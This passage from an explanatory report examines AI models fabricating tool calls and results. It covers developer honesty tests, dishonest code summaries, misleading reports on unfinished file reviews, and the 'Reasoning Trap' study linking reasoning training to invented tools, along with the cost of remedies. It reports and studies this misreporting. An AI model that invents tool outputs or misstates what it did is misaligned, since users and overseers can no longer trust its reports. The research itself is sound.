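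The earlier models often wrote out a complete tool call and a result, as if a command line or a database had run it. These results resemble the observations a model makes up when a text-based harness has no stop sequence, but here no tool existed, so no harness could have supplied a real result. The model needed to say that it lacked the tool, as Mythos Preview did before offering an alternative.

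The news article *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on requests for an unavailable tool, and that its writers could not independently verify Anthropic's results. If Anthropic kept the test the same, the hallucination rate fell from 74.0% for Opus 4.6 to 10.5% for Opus 4.7. However, Opus 4.6 had done worse than Opus 4.5.

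Anthropic's test differs from OpenAI's browsing test in what the model can see. In OpenAI's test, the browser returns an error code that contradicts the model's claim, whereas the model in Anthropic's test gets no tool output and must notice that the tool is missing from its instructions. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries from Anthropic's system card, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure doesn't distinguish summaries that invent a test run from those that exaggerate a real result.

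Both developers report large improvements on tests that they ran and graded themselves. However, in the independent file-review experiments by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-luna gave misleading reports on most of their incomplete reviews. The tools in those experiments worked, and training with broken tools may not cover that situation.

### Does training for reasoning make it worse?

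In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether stronger reasoning itself makes models more likely to claim to have tools they don't. They wrote requests that each required a particular tool, 296 for each of two conditions. In the no-tool condition, the model had no tools, and the user asked for one by name. In the distractor condition, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judged the responses.

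In the no-tool condition, a response counted as a hallucination if the model made up a tool and its output. In the distractor condition, it counted as one if the model tried to use the irrelevant tool or made up a better one.

In the main experiment, Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on tasks that require tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before each tool call, and the other called tools directly. The data, reward and other settings were the same. The table also includes two remedies that the researchers tried on the version with reasoning. In the table, reward is the model's score on separate tasks where suitable tools were available.

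| Model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus a prompt instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training with reasoning raised hallucination far more than training without it. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step, not with reinforcement learning in general. However, the model trained with reasoning also learned the task much better, and some of its hallucinations may come from a stronger tendency to use tools. Relative to the gain in reward, hallucination in the no-tool condition rose roughly twice as much with reasoning as without it. This suggests that reasoning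 itself contributes to the increase, but comparing the two models at the same reward would be a better test.

A second experiment suggests that habit doesn't fully explain the hallucination. The researchers trained the same original model on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that involve no tools, and hallucination still rose in both conditions as training went on. Worse instruction following doesn't fully explain it either, because training with tools lowered the model's scores on two tests of that ability by only 2.6 and 1.4 points. Its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

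### Switching reasoning on and off

Yin and colleagues also compared existing models with and without stronger reasoning. Two of the models had learned to reason by distillation, or training on the output of a stronger reasoning model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that the user can turn on or off.

| Model | Version | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor |
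|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The version with more reasoning hallucinated more in every comparison. The Qwen3 comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning best because they use one model in two modes, and they mostly show small increases. For Qwen3-8B without tools, the increase from 4.1% to 5.4% is four responses out of 296. Only its increase in the distractor condition is clearly too large to be chance. The distilled models show much bigger increases, but distillation changes more about a model than how much it reasons.

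Turning thinking on also differs from training for stronger reasoning. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments with planted faults, agents that wrote out their reasoning gave fewer unsupported answers than those that didn't. The agents had tools and often another way to reach the answer, so thinking longer could help them find it. In the no-tool condition, thinking can at best lead the model to say it can't help.

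Yin and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model they had trained on mathematics. For mathematics problems, the similarity between its internal representations and the original model's stayed above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. For requests that needed a tool, the similarity fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. A simple classifier applied to the late layers could distinguish hallucinated from correct responses more than 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These changes accompany the increase in hallucination, but the researchers acknowledge that the changes don't fully explain it.

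### The cost of the remedies

The prompt instruction not to use any tool the model had not been given lowered hallucination by less than three points in the no-tool condition and by about one point in the distractor condition.

Direct preference optimization worked much better, using pairs that preferred admitting the lack of a suitable tool over inventing one. To keep the model from declining everything, the researchers added pairs in which a suitable tool was available and the preferred response used it. Hallucination when the model had no tools fell by 34.4 points, but the reward also fell by about a quarter, from 0.45 to 0.34. The resulting model was still better at using tools than the original, but also still more likely to invent them.

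Yin and colleagues tested only two remedies on one small model, which is too little evidence for their claim that this trade-off is fundamental and that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". GPT-5's results on broken tools at least show that a developer can release a more capable reasoning model that makes fewer false claims than the last one. OpenAI rewarded admissions during reinforcement learning, whereas Yin and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination afterwards. They acknowledge that they did not test changes to the reward.

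### From missing tools to false results

*The Reasoning Trap* applies only partly to false claims about tool results, because no tool in it ever returns anything relevant. In the no-tool condition, hallucination includes making up a tool's output, but the user names the tool, so a model might reasonably assume it exists.

The distractor condition provides less evidence about whether models misreport tool results. A model that sends a weather question to a calculator has chosen the wrong tool but hasn't yet made any claim about the weather. In a working harness, the calculator would return an error and the model could still answer honestly, so an agent could have a rate of 100% in this condition without ever misreporting a result. The prompt for reasoning models also told them to think and then call a function, which discouraged them from declining.

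The study covers only single-step requests, so it doesn't show whether a model that invents a tool it doesn't have would also misreport a real tool's failure. A more direct test would give both versions of the trained model a real tool, make the tool fail partway through a task, and compare their answers with the record of the tool calls.
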